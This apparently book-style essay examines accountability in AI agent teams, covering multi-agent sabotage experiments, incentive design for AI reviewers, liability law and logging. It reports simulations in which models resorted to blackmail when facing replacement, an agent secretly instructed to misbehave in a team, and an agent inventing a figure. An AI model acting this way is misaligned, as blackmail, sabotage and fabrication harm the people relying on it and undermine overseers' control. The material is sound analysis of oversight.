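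The restored state can be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots of a test environment at 24 points. Copies of the same snapshot always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots hadn't saved the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Once that position was restored too, every copy matched the original run. The departures never changed the final result and the experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show how often reruns mislead in practice.

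### When naming the culprit helps

An accusation can still be useful while the work is going on. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) gave teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents three minutes to make soup in a simulated kitchen. In three-quarters of the 720 episodes, one agent had secret instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It either broke its promises, took over its colleagues' jobs or left ingredients in inconvenient places. All the teams were told to point out problems, and half were also told to identify who was causing them.

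| Misbehaviour | Named the culprit | Named the culprit and described the problem in one message | Soups, ordinary instructions | Soups, told to find culprits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Broken promises | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Taking over jobs | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaced ingredients | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Teams named the culprit most often when it misplaced ingredients, but they recovered least in those cases. They typically repeated an order such as "bring the tomato slice to the board now" without working out where the slice had gone. They recovered best from broken promises, where they most often both named the culprit and diagnosed the problem. But Heo and colleagues compared only three kinds of misbehaviour and didn't vary the diagnosis, so broken promises may simply be easier to work around.

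Reprimands could not change the culprit's behaviour, because the experimenters had made its actions independent of its colleagues' messages. The other agents recovered by reorganising their own work. In 48.3% of the corrective messages about broken promises, the sender changed its own plan instead of giving the culprit an order.

Telling agents to look for culprits reduced the output of teams with no culprit by 37.5%, or 3 soups, because the agents treated ordinary delays as somebody's fault and kept interrupting one another. In teams where an agent misplaced ingredients, the same instruction raised output by 2.1 soups. If that were the only kind of misbehaviour, the instruction would raise average output only if more than 59% of teams had a culprit.

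### Does it help to penalise an AI agent?

A penalty deters a worker who expects it, dislikes it and can change what he does. Deleting a subagent after a failure does little to deter the next one, which starts from the same weights and doesn't know that the last one was deleted. A threat in the prompt might have some effect, but GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown when its continuation would profit. Threats can also do harm. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

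Retraining does change later copies, but what they learn depends on which agent the developer penalises. If it penalises only the reviewer for the invented figure, the research agent has no reason to look figures up. If it penalises only the research agent, for making the first error, the reviewer has no reason to check. If it splits the penalty equally, each agent bears only half the loss. With a common reward, both agents bear the full loss, and the developer doesn't need to decide who was at fault.

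Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, an AI reviewer keeps no profit, so a developer would have to give it a score that rises and falls as the profit would. Suppose that an error the reviewer misses costs the principal L, and a false alarm costs F. A reviewer that thinks a piece of work has a probability p of being wrong should flag it if pL is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + L).

If a missed error costs $90 and a false alarm costs $10, the reviewer should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A reviewer that loses points only for missed errors will flag everything, much as the kitchen agents did when told to find culprits, while one penalized only for false alarms will flag nothing. An owner's profit already reflects both costs, but a developer has to include both in the score and find out which errors the reviewer missed, for example by planting some errors in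 the work.

The reviewer's judgement can also depend on how the principal presents the work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models saw the same false claim either as their own reasoning or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that judges may disagree even when they have the same evidence and definitions.

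The reviewer has nothing to lose, however good the score, so a person or a firm must hold the real residual claim. The principal can keep the claim and test the reviewer. A company that rents out reviewers could also take on part of the claim by promising to pay for errors the reviewers miss.

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. An AI agent with this status could hold a deposit and lose it after a failure. But the deposit would come from the agent's owner, who could limit their liability by using a poorly funded agent.

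### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson held individuals responsible for what they had helped to cause, unless they had acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their fault. He rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats people alike even when they contributed very different things.

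With a team of AI agents, one company may train the model, another may write the software that connects the agents, and a third may write their instructions and use the results. If an invented figure costs a client money, each company can point to another's contribution as the cause.

The law deals with part of this problem by not counting the AI agent among the parties who can be held responsible. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ruled on a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else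 was at fault.

Developers can be liable too. The European Union's new product liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. A person who suffers injury or property damage must show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them, and the companies then divide the payment among themselves. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or its link to the damage. These rules don't cover a business client's lost profits, which are usually a matter of contract.

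Such rules spare the victim from tracing the fault, but dividing the loss can bring back free-riding. Suppose a developer and a deployer always split a possible loss of $10 million equally, and either could reduce its probability by one percentage point for $60,000. The precaution would save $100,000 on average, but the company that paid for it would save only $50,000, so neither would buy it. Charging the whole loss to a company that skipped a reasonable precaution would restore the incentive, but a court would then need evidence of what each company had done.

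### Identifiers and records

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes three sources of evidence: identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, monitoring while it works, and logs of what it did. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests attaching an identifier to each running instance of a system, so that people who deal with that instance can look up information about it.

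For a team of copies, identifying only the model would not be enough. A useful record for a subagent would include its model version, its instructions, what it had read, which orchestrator started it and which firm was behind the team. TraceElephant's results support recording the inputs, since accuracy was much lower without them.

The EU's AI Act includes a more limited duty of this kind. Systems it classes as high-risk must be able to log events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Detailed logs reduce privacy, because they contain whatever customers and employees told the agents. And although they show which agent did what, people must still decide whether the research agent or the reviewer should have caught the error.

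### Does having one owner make it simpler?

When one firm runs all the agents, accountability to outsiders should be simpler than in a human firm. A client doesn't need to know which subagent failed to make a claim. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside his job, but an AI agent isn't a separate person the firm can blame. Inside the firm, the owner can read the agents' messages without their consent and can rerun a step with a different copy.

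*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different principals and keep private information from one another. Some of the failures it lists can't occur when all the agents work for one principal. For example, an act can serve one principal faithfully and fail another.

One owner doesn't prevent the agents from failing together, however. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, considered teams inside one organisation that controls how every agent is set up. They warn that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and identify six ways in which such teams fail:

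- one agent's errors spread through the others;
- agents misunderstand one another or lose information;
- similar models fail on the same inputs;
- agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them;
- agents make wrong assumptions about what the others know or want;
- agents pursue separate objectives that are reasonable individually but produce a poor result together.

Only the last is close to moral hazard in teams. Reid and colleagues focused on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones because they thought most of the risk to organisations in 2025 came from agents that weren't capable enough.

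Their example of a new employee shows how responsibility can stay divided even within one firm. An agent in human resources processes the hire, another in IT grants access to computer systems, and a third in finance sets up pay. If the new employee gets access to confidential files, each department may show that its own agent followed instructions. The firm is still liable, but perhaps nobody in it was responsible for how the agents worked together. The firm could avoid this by putting one manager in charge of the whole process in advance.

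That manager would share responsibility with fewer people than a manager in a human firm, where an accountant can refuse to sign and a professional body can strike off a careless engineer. He would also have to answer for far more work than he could read. Thompson's excuse of ignorance would protect him from blame for an error that reasonable checks would have missed, but not if he had chosen to run a thousand agents without keeping records or sampling their work.
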